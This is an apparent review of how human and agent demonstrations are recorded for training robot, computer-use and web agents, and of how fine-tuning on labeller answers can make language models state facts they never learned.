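Han and colleagues also compared their method on a table-clearing task with HG-DAgger, in which a person takes over from a running robot. Collecting a frame took 413 ms with the robot and 73 ms without it, or about 83 minutes versus 15 for the 12,000 frames in each round. The handheld method also scored about five points higher, but its policy used the progress labels, so the result does not show that handheld corrections are better than corrections on the robot.

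Recordings from a handheld gripper may not be equivalent to the data DAgger collects, because the person's hand determines which states come up, not the learner's own mistakes. Disagreement between the policy's predictions and the person's actions shows where the policy would start to go wrong, but the recording doesn't show where it would have ended up or how the arm would have behaved there.

### Handheld and teleoperated data on the same tasks

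Shen and colleagues' device can also control a robot, so they could compare the two kinds of data collected with the same device. They trained $\pi_{0.5}$ on each kind and ran 22 trials on each of the four tasks.

| Demonstrations per task | Average success | Collection time per task |
|---|---|---|
| 25 teleoperated | 70.5% | 30 min |
| 25 handheld | 42.0% | 14 min |
| 50 handheld | 59.1% | 28 min |
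| 100 handheld | 78.4% | 56 min |

The times are based on the operators' average rates of 8.4 teleoperated and 17.8 handheld demonstrations per ten minutes. With the same number of demonstrations, policies trained on teleoperated ones were clearly better. They were also ahead when each method had about half an hour of collection time, by 70.5% to 59.1%, although two equally good policies would differ by that much about one time in nine. The times exclude resetting the objects and recovering from failures, which tends to take longer with a robot.

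Shen and colleagues suggest that teleoperated data have an advantage because they come from the robot itself and reflect its appearance and way of moving. The arm poses in both kinds of recording were measured positions rather than commanded ones, so commands that reach beyond the surface, like those that pressed the sanitizer pump, cannot explain the difference.

*HiFi-UMI* (Simple AI, 2026) reports that models trained on handheld demonstrations performed nearly the same as models trained on teleoperated ones, but with far more handheld demonstrations. Its device records from six cameras, including two on the operator's head that track the hands to within about 3 mm. For each of four tasks, the team trained three models on either 3,200 handheld demonstrations or about 300 teleoperated ones.

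| Model | Handheld | Teleoperated |
|---|---|---|
| StarVLA-QwenPI | 51.3% | 53.8% |
| OpenPI-$\pi_{0.5}$ | 77.5% | 74.4% |
| LingBot-VA | 56.9% | 57.5% |

Each figure comes from 160 trials, so a real difference of up to about ten points could have gone unnoticed. The teleoperated data also had the advantage of being recorded in the room where the team tested the robot, while all the handheld data came from elsewhere.

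In a separate experiment on inserting a remote control into a box, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 37.5% of trials with 400 handheld demonstrations, 70% with 1,600 and 85% with 3,200. With the 300 teleoperated demonstrations, it succeeded in 77.5%. On this task, one teleoperated demonstration was about as useful as five to ten handheld ones, though this estimate is uncertain because each policy had only 40 trials. The total hours differed less, with 10 to 20 hours of handheld demonstrations per task against 3 to 7 hours of teleoperated ones. Teleoperation also needed a second person to reset the scene and watch for safety.

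With LingBot-VA, policies trained on handheld data made larger, more continuous movements, while those trained on teleoperated data made more small corrections. On the insertion task, the handheld-trained policy often grasped decisively but needed several attempts when contact went wrong. It succeeded in 42.5% of trials, compared with 50% for the teleoperation-trained policy. The difference is only three trials in 40, but it fits the concern that handheld recordings contain too few recoveries.

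Some teams mix handheld and teleoperated data. In *UMI-Live for In-The-Wild Bimanual Robotics Data Collection* (2026), $\pi_{0.5}$ put six oranges in a bowl in nine of ten trials when 5% of its training data were teleoperated, and in all ten when 10% were. No policy in that comparison was trained on handheld data alone, so we can't tell how much the teleoperated data helped.

### Fitting the recording to the robot

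Other changes deal with the mismatch between person and robot before training starts. Simple AI replays every recorded path on a simulated robot and discards the ones the robot cannot follow, about 2% of those that reach this check. *FeasibleCap* (2026) checks during recording instead and guides the demonstrator in real time according to the robot's limits. In *DexUMI*, Xu and colleagues build the limits into the device. The demonstrator wears an exoskeleton that allows only movements the robot's hand can make but still lets the demonstrator touch the object directly. Software replaces the human hand in the video with a robot hand.

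Even a two-fingered handheld gripper may not match the robot's. *HandUMI* (2026) uses interchangeable fingertips that copy those of the gripper already installed on the robot, and its jaws slide in parallel.

According to *Mobile UMI* (2026), a wrist camera sees too little for a robot that has to drive across a room. A chest camera shows more, but each step the person takes shifts the recorded position of the hand, and a policy cannot distinguish this shift from a deliberate reach. Recording the hand's position relative to the chest solves this problem.

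### How companies collected data in 2026

*How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) notes that teleoperation remains widely used despite its cost, but companies now have several alternatives. In October 2026, *日薪120元，我给机器人当“老师”*, published by the Chinese business site 钛媒体 (TMTPost), described workers who are recorded folding clothes, making beds and washing dishes, for 120 yuan a day according to the headline. It listed headset teleoperation, UMI-style handheld grippers and first-person cameras as the three main methods. *Sensors, head-mounted cameras, recordings* (Viola Zhou, 2026) reported that the Chinese industry was mobilising large numbers of people for this work, and *WRC 2026：具身数采凶猛，千军万马集体入场*, from 雷峰网 (Leiphone), found everyone from technology giants to parts makers entering the business. In the United States, the start-up Memories.ai launched a platform for gig workers who film themselves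 doing physical tasks, and it told Shao (2026), in *In the Race for Robot Training Data*, that its customers include three frontier AI labs. One company, Simple AI, says it has processed more than 20,000 hours of handheld recordings, compared with the 2,976 hours that the AgiBot World project collected with 100 robots.

A head-mounted camera is easier to use than a handheld gripper, but its video contains no gripper positions or commands, so software has to infer the actions from the images. *RwoR* (2025) converts recordings of bare hands into robot demonstrations. Across nine tasks, policies trained on the converted recordings succeeded 78% of the time on average, compared with 82% for policies trained on UMI data.

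## Recording people at work on a computer

A person at a computer is easier to record than a person folding clothes, because every action passes through a mouse or keyboard that software can log. The trained policy uses the same clicks and key presses, so nobody has to translate a hand's movements into a robot's. But the log is far more detailed than a policy needs, so software has to group the logged events into actions and match each action with a screenshot.

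*OPENCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes open tools, data and models for computer-use agents, which operate ordinary programs by looking at the screen and issuing clicks and key presses. Its recorder, AgentNet Tool, runs in the background on the demonstrators' own computers. It saves screen video, mouse and keyboard signals, and accessibility trees, which are structured text lists of the elements on a screen, made for screen readers. More than 600 people used it to record the AgentNet dataset, which contains 22,625 tasks on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, averaging 18.6 steps. The policies trained on these recordings observe the screen only through screenshots.

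The recording tool's instructions suggest that it sometimes disrupts people's work, although Wang and colleagues say it does not. XLANG Lab's *Annotation Pipeline*, the guide for people making recordings, tells them not to click or type while the tool's icon is red, because the tool is reading data from the computer. XLANG Lab's *Freqently Asked Questions (FAQs) for Mac* advises against very long videos, which may fail to upload, and suggests avoiding the Mac's Calendar app if recording it makes the tool hang. Wang and colleagues also rejected tasks that had fewer than five steps or contained private information. These limits affect which tasks a policy can learn from.

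### From raw events to actions

A typical task produces thousands of mouse and keyboard signals. One task suggested to annotators in *What tasks can we annotate?* is to set up a Zoom meeting with a colleague whose email address is on Slack, a messaging app. Suppose the mouse reports its position 100 times a second while the person looks up that address:

| What the person does | Raw events | Saved action |
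|---|---|---|
| Moves to the search box and clicks | 82 | Click |
| Types "jl" | 4 | Write "jl" |
| Presses Enter | 2 | Press Enter |
| Waits two seconds for the results | 0 | None |
| Scrolls down six notches | 6 | Scroll down by six |
| Hovers over a name until a profile card opens | 70 | Move, or nothing |
| Drags across the address to select it | 142 | Move, then drag |
| Presses Ctrl+C | 4 | Hotkey Ctrl+C |

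The software reduces 310 events to seven or eight actions. It treats mouse movement as preparation for a click or drag and keeps only where the movement starts and ends. It combines scrolls in one direction into a single action that records the total number of wheel notches, and it joins consecutive key presses into a string of text.

*ShowUI-Aloha* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows part of a real log from a similar recorder. Someone clicks a search bar, types "GITHUB" and clicks again, which takes 2.8 seconds and produces 17 log entries. Merging reduces these to three actions and removes the one-second pause before the last click, when the person was presumably reading the search results.

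Merged recordings can still be useful. In ShowUI-Aloha, a language model turns the merged actions into a written guide, which an agent consults while it does a similar task. The agent completed 19 of 30 tasks with the guide and 11 without it.

AgentNet's action list includes a command to wait, but the recordings seem to contain practically no waits. In Wang and colleagues' counts across 41,428 tasks, the other actions add up to 100%. This is to be expected, because waiting produces no input event. A policy trained on these recordings therefore gets few if any examples of waiting for a page to finish loading. Robot recordings have the opposite problem, because they save a pause as many frames of "stay", which can make a policy stall.

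It is less clear how hovering is treated, because Wang and colleagues give no rule for it. Cursor moves make up about 9% of actions on Windows and macOS and 4.5% on Ubuntu. Some only bring the cursor to the start of a drag, but even if every drag had one such move, about half the moves would remain, and some of those are probably hovers. If the software dropped the hover in the Slack example, a policy repeating the saved actions would never open the profile card and so could not select the address.

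Merging scrolls into one action removes the views the person saw while scrolling. A person looking for a name scrolls until it appears, but the saved action pairs "scroll down by six" with a picture in which the name is not yet visible. The policy has to predict a distance that the person chose by looking. AgentNetBench, the test that Wang and colleagues built from held-out recordings, would not reveal errors in this distance, because it checks a scroll's position and direction but not its length.

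The recordings also reflect people's equipment. Scrolling makes up 5.5% of actions on macOS and 2.1% on Ubuntu, which Wang and colleagues attribute to Apple's trackpads, although the people and tasks differed too. Policies still learned across systems. Adding Windows and macOS recordings to a set of Ubuntu ones helped raise success on Ubuntu tasks from 9.8% to 18.5%, though the larger set also had 3,000 more Ubuntu recordings.

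### Choosing the screenshot

Wang and colleagues argue that the last video frame before a click, though the obvious one to store with the action, can reveal where to click because the cursor is already on the target.

Suppose a person has to choose in a dialog whether to save a file. They read the dialog, start moving the mouse at 11.2 seconds, reach the "Save" button at 11.8 and click at 12.0.

| Frame | Where the cursor is | What the policy could learn |
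|---|---|---|
| Just before 12.0 s | On "Save" | Click wherever the cursor is |
| Just before 11.2 s | Where the previous click left it | Read the dialog and choose "Save" |

The first rule fits the recordings perfectly but fails when the policy runs, because the cursor is then wherever the policy's own last action left it. The dashboard light that comes on when a driver brakes causes the same problem. To avoid it, AgentNet's software goes back to the start of the mouse movement and searches backwards from there for the last visually distinct frame. This also removes the hand's travel time from the gap between frame and action, without the fixed delay estimate that researchers used for games.

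The argument is sound, but Wang and colleagues did not train a policy on the later frames for comparison, so the size of the problem is unknown. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives one example of a cursor misleading an agent. The agent had to select some text and then align it to the right, but the cursor was over the alignment button, so the agent clicked the button without selecting the text. The example doesn't show that the agent learned to do this from its training screenshots.

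An earlier frame may not show the target yet. If a menu opens only when the cursor passes over it, its items are not on the screen when the movement begins, and the policy would learn to click something absent from the frame. Wang and colleagues describe no check for this. *T2T Technical Report* (Xie, Fei and colleagues, 2026) sets stricter conditions for demonstrations extracted from tutorial videos. The software looks for the latest frame in which the layout matches the moment of the action, the target is visible and the cursor is elsewhere. If no frame qualifies, it keeps the ordinary one and flags the step.

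A screenshot paired with a typing action can also reveal part of the text to be typed. In the ShowUI-Aloha example, the screenshot stored with the action of typing "GITHUB" already shows "gi" in the search bar. That recording is used only to guide an agent, but a policy trained on such pairs would get a hint during training that it won't have when it runs. To avoid this, the screenshot has to come from before the first key press.

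### Reasons written afterwards

The log records where someone clicked, but not why. A policy trained directly on the screenshots and actions from about 27,000 recordings succeeded on only 4.4% of tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in real desktop software.

Wang and colleagues therefore had a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write reasoning for every step, for about $0.60 per task. The model first compares the screenshots before and after the action and judges whether the step was correct and necessary. It then writes the reasoning, with access to the goal, the earlier steps and the action itself. A red marker shows exactly where each mouse action took place. The model also rewrites vague task descriptions, so even the stated goal may no longer be in the person's words.

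The policy learns to write this reasoning before it acts. Its training examples come in three lengths: a short description of the action, the same description with a thought before it, and a version that also describes the screen. Wang and colleagues tested several of these choices on OSWorld:

| What changed | Version | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of reasoning in training | Shorter, from an earlier method | 11.5% |
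| | Longer, with reflection on errors | 15.3% |
| Lengths used in training | Thought and action only | 13.1% |
| | All three lengths | 18.5% |
| What the policy writes when tested | Action description only | 16.9% |
| | Thought and action | 18.5% |
| | Screen description, thought and action | 17.6% |

Longer reasoning raised the score by 3.8 points, or about 14 tasks. Three runs of one finished OpenCUA model ranged from 23.1% to 26.2%, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. The policy did almost as well when it skipped the thought at test time, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from training on the reasoning. But the full method also changed how the policy receives past steps and what other data it trains on, so reasoning alone does not explain the rise from 4.4% to 18.5%.

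The largest model, OpenCUA-72B, reached 45.0% on a corrected version of the benchmark, the best result for an open model at the time. It also trained on 8,000 recordings of a software agent, so its score doesn't measure the effect of human demonstrations alone. In October 2026, Bang and colleagues reported higher OSWorld scores for newer agents, with 70.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 54.9% for EvoCUA-32B, an open model.

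The added reasons may not be the person's own, because the language model is given the action before it writes the reason. Suppose someone schedules a meeting for Tuesday because they remember that a colleague is away on Wednesday. Nothing on the screen shows this, but the model still has to give a reason, and it might write that Tuesday is the first free day. The policy then learns a rule the person never followed. This is the same as the hidden-block problem, but harder to spot because the action now comes with a plausible explanation.

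Wang and colleagues have the model check its reasoning against the screenshots and the action, but they do not compare that reasoning with the annotators' own explanations. A false reason can still help if it directs the policy to something that predicts the right action, so we can't infer from the higher scores whether the reasons are true. Asking some annotators why they clicked would show how often their reasons differ from the model's.

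### Learning from recorded mistakes

Earlier projects asked for recordings in which every step was correct. Wang and colleagues accept recordings with mistakes, because a policy trained only on perfect work gets no examples of noticing and fixing an error.

Suppose a person has to insert a table with two columns, inserts one with three, and then deletes a column. The language model marks the insertion as wrong, and the policy does not train on that step. The policy does train on the deletion, with reasoning that mentions the extra column, so it can learn the correction without learning the mistake.

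The policy also receives several recent screenshots, which can show whether its last action had any effect. Three screenshots worked substantially better than one, and five added little more. Several of the robot policies discussed earlier got worse when they received past observations, but completed actions did not separate those observations the way they separate screenshots.

It is unclear how many mistakes remain in the dataset. In its guide, XLANG Lab tells annotators to review their recordings and delete any action that wasn't needed to complete the task. Under that rule, someone who opened the wrong menu and closed it again should delete both actions, which removes the kind of example Wang and colleagues want to keep.

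They also did not compare the same policy trained with and without the mistakes. They suggest that the longer reasoning helped by improving error correction, but it also added more planning and detail. The finished agents still repeated actions that had no effect and often failed to notice small errors, such as text inserted one character away from the right place.

Bang and colleagues studied a different kind of correction, in which the agent returns to an earlier state before trying again. This matters when a mistake has side effects. For example, someone who has overwritten a file can't restore it by carrying on with the task.

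To test this, the researchers took an agent's successful runs and kept only those that succeeded on every replay. They brought the computer to a point partway through a run, let the agent go wrong for one or five steps, and gave it a chance to go back. Then they replayed the rest of the original run. A recovery counted if the replay completed the task and the recovered screen matched the screen from before the mistakes.

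Agents seldom returned to an earlier state without being told to. EvoCUA-32B did so less than 1% of the time on average. Instructing agents to go back raised success by about 18 points on average, mostly among general-purpose models. Models with further training on computer tasks gained much less, and Bang and colleagues suggest that training on recordings that only move forward may have weakened their ability to go back. This explanation is tentative because the models also differed in size and in other training.

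They did not test OpenCUA, whose training examples mostly teach a policy to correct an error and continue. Recordings of people undoing their mistakes might teach both skills, if annotators didn't delete those recordings.

Going back is also worthwhile only if it is accurate. When Bang and colleagues added explicit recovery to whole tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose from 70.3% to 71.8%, while EvoCUA-32B's fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. Each figure is an average of two runs, and the changes are about as large as the variation between runs.

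### Videos without an input log

Tutorial videos show a great deal of computer work but don't include a record of the keys and clicks. OpenAI's Minecraft project VPT (Video PreTraining, 2022) popularized inferring them. The researchers logged contractors' inputs as they played and trained a model to infer each input from the frames before and after it. They then used this model to label about 70,000 hours of online video and trained a policy on the labelled video by behaviour cloning.

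Xie and colleagues apply the idea to ordinary software. Their system finds moments when a small part of the screen changes, asks GPT-5.5 which action caused the change, and uses another model to locate the target. From 16,974 videos it produced about 938,000 steps. Its instructions to GPT-5.5 deal with several actions that a video shows badly or not at all:

| Action | What is missing from the video | What the system does |
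|---|---|---|
| Scrolling | The number of wheel notches | Estimates how far the content moved, with one full screen counted as 10 |
| Dragging a rotary knob | Where the person released the mouse button, because the knob turns in place | Leaves out the drag if nothing else identifies the spot |
| Hovering | Whether the person meant to hover | Keeps the hover only if it visibly changed the screen |
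| Keyboard shortcuts | The keys | Infers them from the result and the narration |

An input log contains the exact number of scroll-wheel notches, but Xie and colleagues point out that the distance scrolled per notch differs between devices. Six notches might move a page half a screen on one computer and a full screen on another. The estimate from video is less exact, but it describes how far the page moved.

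Videos also show when users wait. Waits make up 3.7% of the extracted steps, compared with almost none in AgentNet, because GPT-5.5 can detect when the screen changes without an action from the user.

To test the data, Xie and colleagues trained an existing model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on about 350,000 of the resulting examples. Its score on AgentNetBench rose from 63.6% to 65.2%. The score for mouse moves rose from 13% to 31%, but the score for shortcuts fell from 27% to 17%. The fall could be explained by training videos that often don't show which keys were pressed, but the test has only 30 shortcuts. On a separate test of phone tasks, the model's score for waiting fell slightly, from 23.6% to 20.5%, even though its training data included waits. Xie and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell from a single screenshot whether something is still loading.

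All these tests score one predicted action at a time against a recording or a written instruction. Xie and colleagues have not yet tested whether the model completes more tasks on a live computer, where it would have to deal with the results of its own mistakes.

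## People and software agents demonstrating the same web tasks

A software agent can also produce the demonstrations. Its actions are already commands, so nobody has to reconstruct them from mouse events. In *MolmoWeb*, Gupta, Wolters and colleagues (2026) tested whether a policy learns as much from an agent's demonstrations as from a person's.

MolmoWeb is a family of open web agents from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). At each step, the model receives the instruction, a screenshot, the page's address and title, and its own last ten actions. It then writes a short thought and one browser action. The final training data include 36,000 trajectories by crowdworkers and 105,000 by software agents. They also include shorter recordings of single skills, paths that a script followed from link to link, and exercises in reading screenshots.

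### Two ways to record a web task

One task was to search for coffee on a pharmacy's website, filter by brand and pickup, and open the most relevant product. Crowdworkers did tasks like this in Chrome while an extension recorded events and screenshots. A side panel listed the steps for them to tick off. If a filter did not exist, they noted the problem and recorded their best attempt. The extension could miss events, so workers were instructed to wait after every action until the page had loaded and the extension had taken a screenshot. Workers who went too fast got a warning.

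The main agent, Gemini 3 Flash, worked from the accessibility tree without seeing the page. It chose each interactive element by its number in the tree. Software converted that number into a screen position and saved a screenshot, so the human and agent recordings have the same format. For a third of the agent trajectories, an additional model set subgoals and another used screenshots to check progress. Adding these models raised the agent's own success rate on WebVoyager, a web benchmark, from 74.4% to 78.5%.

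| | Crowdworker | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sees | The displayed page | The accessibility tree |
| Picks a target by | Pointing at it | Naming its number |
| Scrolls | Any distance, on the page or inside one element | One full screen, on the page only |
| Drags and drops | Yes | No |
| Reasoning text | Generated after the recording | Produced during the run |
| Who checks success | A human reviewer | A language model |

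The human trajectories are longer. Gupta and colleagues list an average of 20.8 steps for them, compared with 11.4 for the single agent. However, their totals give a human average of about 17.

### What the human recordings added

Ai2's release announcement, *MolmoWeb* (2026), describes the benchmarks. WebVoyager covers 15 popular websites, Online-Mind2Web covers 136, and DeepShop consists of shopping queries on Amazon. In each, a model judges whether the agent completed the task. The experiments below used an earlier, smaller version of the training data and allowed 30 steps per task.

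| Training data | Trajectories | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the mixture | | 44.5% | 11.7% |
| 10% of the mixture | | 63.2% | 20.4% |
| Whole mixture | | 68.5% | 21.9% |
| Human only | 28,000 | 27.8% | 13.2% |
| Synthetic only | 106,000 | 67.8% | 22.0% |
| Synthetic and human | 134,000 | 68.5% | 21.4% |

Adding 28,000 human trajectories to the synthetic ones raised the score on one benchmark and lowered it on the other, both by less than a point. On WebVoyager, training on 1% of the mixture produced a considerably higher score than training on all the human recordings alone.

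Gupta and colleagues offer several explanations. The human trajectories were fewer, and their tasks resembled the benchmarks less. People also scrolled by varying distances and used some actions the agents never used, and the reasoning in their recordings was written afterwards.

### The same instructions for both

Researchers gave people and agents the same task instructions and collected 2,700 trajectories from each group. They trained a model on each set, adding the same kind of screenshot exercises to both.

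| Demonstrators | DeepShop | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19.8% | 35.4% | 9.0% |
| Agents | 24.4% | 53.0% | 16.8% |

The model scored higher on all three benchmarks when trained on the agents' trajectories than when trained on people's. Gupta and colleagues give no error bars, so the DeepShop gap could be partly chance, but the 17.6-point gap on WebVoyager is hard to attribute to chance.

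Neither the number of trajectories nor the choice of tasks can explain the gap in this experiment. If the trajectories had their usual lengths, the human set even had more steps, roughly 46,000 compared with 31,000.

Both factors may still have mattered in the larger comparison. The gap on WebVoyager was 40 points there, more than twice as large, while the gap on Online-Mind2Web was about the same (8.8 points against 7.8). The task templates for the synthetic data mainly concerned WebVoyager's own websites, which would produce this pattern. The 2,700 human trajectories also scored 7.6 points higher on WebVoyager than the 28,000 did, so the choice of tasks probably matters more than the number. (The screenshot exercises might also account for some of that, if the larger human set went without them.)

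The other explanations remain guesses, because the two sets of 2,700 still differ in all those respects.

Varying scroll distances in the human demonstrations could plausibly harm the learned policy. If a product is three screens down the page, an agent that scrolls a full screen at a time reaches it in three steps, while a policy that has learned to scroll 40% of a screen at a time needs eight of its 30 allowed steps. The distances are also hard to predict from the screenshot, so they add the kind of inconsistency that Li and colleagues measured as action variance. Making all the human scrolls one screen long and retraining would test whether the variation does harm, but the later screenshots would have to change too.

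Reasoning added after the demonstrations were recorded may also explain some of the difference, since Wang and colleagues found that its style could change a desktop agent's score by several points. To test this fairly, researchers would discard the agents' own reasoning and have one model write new reasoning for both sets of demonstrations. Actions found only in the human data probably explain less, because they are infrequent.

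Gupta and colleagues favour two further explanations for the same-task result. People explore unfamiliar websites and take detours, and the accessibility tree helps an agent go straight to its target. Maniformer's robot experiment gives good reason to suspect the detours, because the policy kept about 90% of the extra distance in its demonstrations.

The tree creates an observation gap, the kind of gap that hurt the policy in the hidden-block experiment. The harm depends on whether the screenshot contains the same information in another form. If the tree labels a funnel icon "Filter", the policy can learn what the icon means, because the icon looks much the same every time. But when the target is a link two screens down, the script that follows links finds it in the tree and scrolls until it is visible, while the policy's screenshot does not show whether the link is there. The scores suggest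 that such cases hurt the policy less than the directness helped it.

The checking procedure may also have favoured the agents. Gupta and colleagues normally kept only the agent trajectories that WebVoyager's judge accepted, and the same judge scores the benchmark. Crowdworkers could end a task by simply acknowledging that it was done, which might teach a policy to give answers that a judge would reject. These factors can't fully explain the result, because training on the agents' data also gave better results on Online-Mind2Web, which uses a different judge.

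### How page scrolling became a habit

MolmoWeb has two scrolling commands. `scroll` moves the page, and `scroll_at` moves whatever is at a given screen position. For example, a shop might list its coffee brands in a small panel with its own scrollbar. To reach a brand further down the list, a person puts the pointer over the panel and turns the wheel, which is recorded as `scroll_at`. The software agents' trajectories never contain that command.

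The model trained only on human data used both commands, but the model trained on the mixture almost always used `scroll`. On a page like this one, it would scroll the page instead of the list of brands. Gupta and colleagues suggest that people and agents do web tasks in two distinct ways, and that the model struggles to learn behaviour that works across both.

People supplied 28,000 of the 134,000 trajectories in that mixture, or 21%. As a rough illustration, suppose people always use `scroll_at` and agents always use `scroll` when they reach the brand panel. The screenshot doesn't indicate which kind of demonstrator to copy, so the policy would learn to give `scroll_at` a probability of 0.21.

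That would still be one scroll in five, but the software that samples the policy's actions favours likely options. It uses a temperature of 0.7, which means raising each probability to the power 1/0.7 and rescaling:

$$\frac{0.21^{1/0.7}}{0.21^{1/0.7}+0.79^{1/0.7}} \approx 0.13$$

The software then keeps only the most likely options that together reach a probability of 0.8. `scroll` now has a probability of 0.87 by itself, so the software discards `scroll_at`. Under these settings, the software keeps `scroll_at` only if more than about 27% of the relevant examples contain it.

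The policy's own history may reinforce the habit. Agents always scroll exactly one screen, and people hardly ever do. Once the policy has scrolled one full screen, its history looks like an agent's, and the most likely next action is the one an agent would take. Swamy and colleagues' cloned policy made a similar mistake when it treated its own lever pulls as evidence of what the expert knew.

The policy could learn to prefer page scrolling even if none of the demonstrators preferred it. Ai2 still lists scrolling inside an element and drag-and-drop among the actions the finished model has difficulty with.

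*OS-Helix* (2026) compares two desktop agents that could write code as well as click at test time. The one trained on demonstrations that included writing code scored 3.05 points higher than the one trained on clicks and key presses alone, so giving an agent a tool does not ensure that it will use the tool well.

### Results from desktop software

Other 2026 studies compare human and agent data, though not on the same tasks. In *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report*, Jung, Lu and colleagues (2026) continued training an existing agent, UI-TARS 7B, on Wang and colleagues' human AgentNet recordings. The agent's success rate on OSWorld fell from 26.3% to between 8% and 10%. Training it instead on 93,000 trajectories produced by the model Kimi-K2.5 raised its success rate to 45.0%.

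The synthetic data had several advantages over the human data. There was more of it, some of its tasks started from OSWorld's own set-up files, and nearly half the labelled trajectories used LibreOffice, an office suite that features heavily in the benchmark. After about as little training on the synthetic data as it got on the human data, the agent scored 27.3%, roughly the same as before training. Training on human recordings doesn't always produce a bad agent either, since OpenCUA-7B, which was trained on AgentNet, scores 25.0%.

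Some of the fall may come from switching an already trained agent to an unfamiliar format. Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2026) saw this with synthetic data in *ANCHOR*, where one model's score dropped from 16.8% to 13.1% after training on 300 trajectories, then rose to 20.6% after 1,000.

They also compared human and agent data more evenly, with 1,000 trajectories of each for the same operating system and applications. The results were nearly the same. Of 214 test tasks, three models solved 11, 10 and 35 when trained on the human data from AgentNet, and 11, 12 and 38 when trained on ordinary synthetic data, in which Claude 4.5 carried out tasks that another model had proposed.

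Wei and colleagues' own method did better, with 15, 17 and 44. It starts from successful agent runs, has people reject any with obvious detours, and branches off into new tasks partway through. The better results fit the idea that directness matters, but branching also made the tasks more varied, which may also have helped.

The quality of demonstrations also varies between agents. In *OS-Helix*, two agents performed the same 800 tasks, and the stronger agent's trajectories trained the better model. The MolmoWeb result is therefore specific to the crowdworkers, agent and tools used. A weaker agent's demonstrations might have trained a worse model than those from the same crowdworkers.

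### What people can still demonstrate

People can drag, scroll inside elements, and use parts of a page that the accessibility tree leaves out. For example, an agent that reads only the tree can't choose a spot on a map that the tree lists as a single image. Gupta and colleagues trained their policy on screenshots partly because a page's underlying structure can be incomplete or misleading when the page builds its content dynamically.

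People can also complete some tasks that the agent cannot. With up to 100 steps, the Gemini agent succeeded on 44.8% of Online-Mind2Web tasks. If its training tasks were equally hard, keeping only successful attempts would remove more than half of the tasks, and those removed would tend to be the hardest.

*WebChain* (Fan, Wan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a dataset of 31,725 human trajectories from 428 websites, gives a different reason for using human data. Bot detection, CAPTCHAs and logins stop agents from recording valuable tasks such as banking or checking out of a shop. MolmoWeb's crowdworkers did not demonstrate such tasks either, because the prompts that generated many of their tasks ruled out logins and personal details, and Ai2 did not train the model on logins or payments. The same-task comparison therefore leaves out the tasks where people have the clearest advantage.

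A benchmark score might not reflect the loss of these abilities. The model trained on the mixture had almost stopped scrolling inside elements, yet it scored 68.5% on WebVoyager, far above the human-only model, which still scrolled this way. Gupta and colleagues do not report how many benchmark tasks require that kind of scrolling, so the effect of losing it is unknown.

Tests built from human recordings can have the same blind spot. Fan and colleagues found that a model's score rose as they increased its training data from 4,000 to 150,000 human steps. They measured this on 1,200 held-out steps, all of them clicks or typing actions, so a model that always scrolled the wrong part of the page would lose no points for it.

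## Written answers and a browser that records the search

The simplest demonstration interface is a text box. A labeller, someone paid to produce training examples for a language model, reads a question and types the ideal answer. Training on these examples, known as supervised fine-tuning, is behaviour cloning with the question as the observation and the answer as the recorded action. This stage follows pre-training, in which the model learns most of its facts by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text.

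A written answer doesn't show how the labeller arrived at it. Someone who knew a date by heart and someone who compared four websites to find it may type the same sentence.

### How a model learns to sound informed

Suppose a labeller who knows when a certain footbridge opened writes "It opened in 1932". The model learned little about the bridge in pre-training, so at best it can assign a 10% probability to each year from 1928 to 1937. Training on the labeller's answer may teach it this one date, which does no harm, but it also teaches the model to answer with a year when asked about other bridges. If it learned equally little about another bridge, it will write an answer such as "It opened in 1935" and be wrong nine times in ten. The probabilities still reflect its uncertainty, but the reader sees only the sampled year.

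The reasoning is the same as for the robot's hidden block. Gao (2021) points out in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* that sampling an answer is equivalent to picking a year at random from the model's own beliefs and then writing what someone who knew that year would write. Engineers could in principle put everything the labeller knew into the question, but they would get no warning if they left something out. The same mismatch affects when the model looks things up. A labeller who rarely needs to check a fact teaches the model to check rarely, and one who is bad at mental arithmetic teaches a more capable model to use a calculator too often.

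A guess can also mislead the rest of the answer, because the model treats its own choice as evidence, as Swamy and colleagues' cloned policy did with its levers. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. A model trained on an expert who always knew the right box picks one at random and then predicts the prize with certainty, although the real chance is one half. Similarly, if labellers' dates are right 99% of the time, a model that has just written "1935" will continue as if that year were 99% likely, perhaps by describing the opening ceremony, although the probability is still 10%.

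John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought the argument to a wider audience in a 2023 talk. In an example reported by The Decoder, the training data contain a question asking for the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, with the answer "Solo". If the model didn't learn that fact in pre-training, training on this pair teaches it to state facts it hasn't learned. Training a small model on a larger model's answers causes the same problem, because the larger model has learned facts that the small one hasn't.

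Labellers can also write "I don't know", but they will do so when they don't know the answer themselves, not when the model doesn't. Schulman proposed using cloning to teach the model how to express doubt, and reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, suggests a high reward for a correct answer, a lower one for abstaining and a strong penalty for an error. With rewards of 1, 0 and −1, the expected reward for an answer that is right with probability $p$ is $2p-1$, so abstaining is better whenever $p$ is below one half. A guess about the bridge with a 10% chance of being right would earn −0.8 on average.

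Goldberg limits the argument to questions that a model has to answer from memory. When the answer is in a text supplied with the question, the labeller and the model have the same information. One reader of Goldberg's essay objected that in OpenAI's InstructGPT study, models trained on written answers made things up less often than both the original model and models given reinforcement learning. Another replied that the advantage over reinforcement learning appeared only at the largest model size. The InstructGPT result is relevant to Goldberg's argument only if the test questions required answers from memory.

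### Training on facts the model did not have

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran an early controlled test on Google's PaLM 2-S. To find out which facts the model already knew, they first asked it each question after ten different sets of worked examples, taking the most likely answer and 16 sampled ones each time. They counted a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, and 36% of the facts were unknown by this measure.

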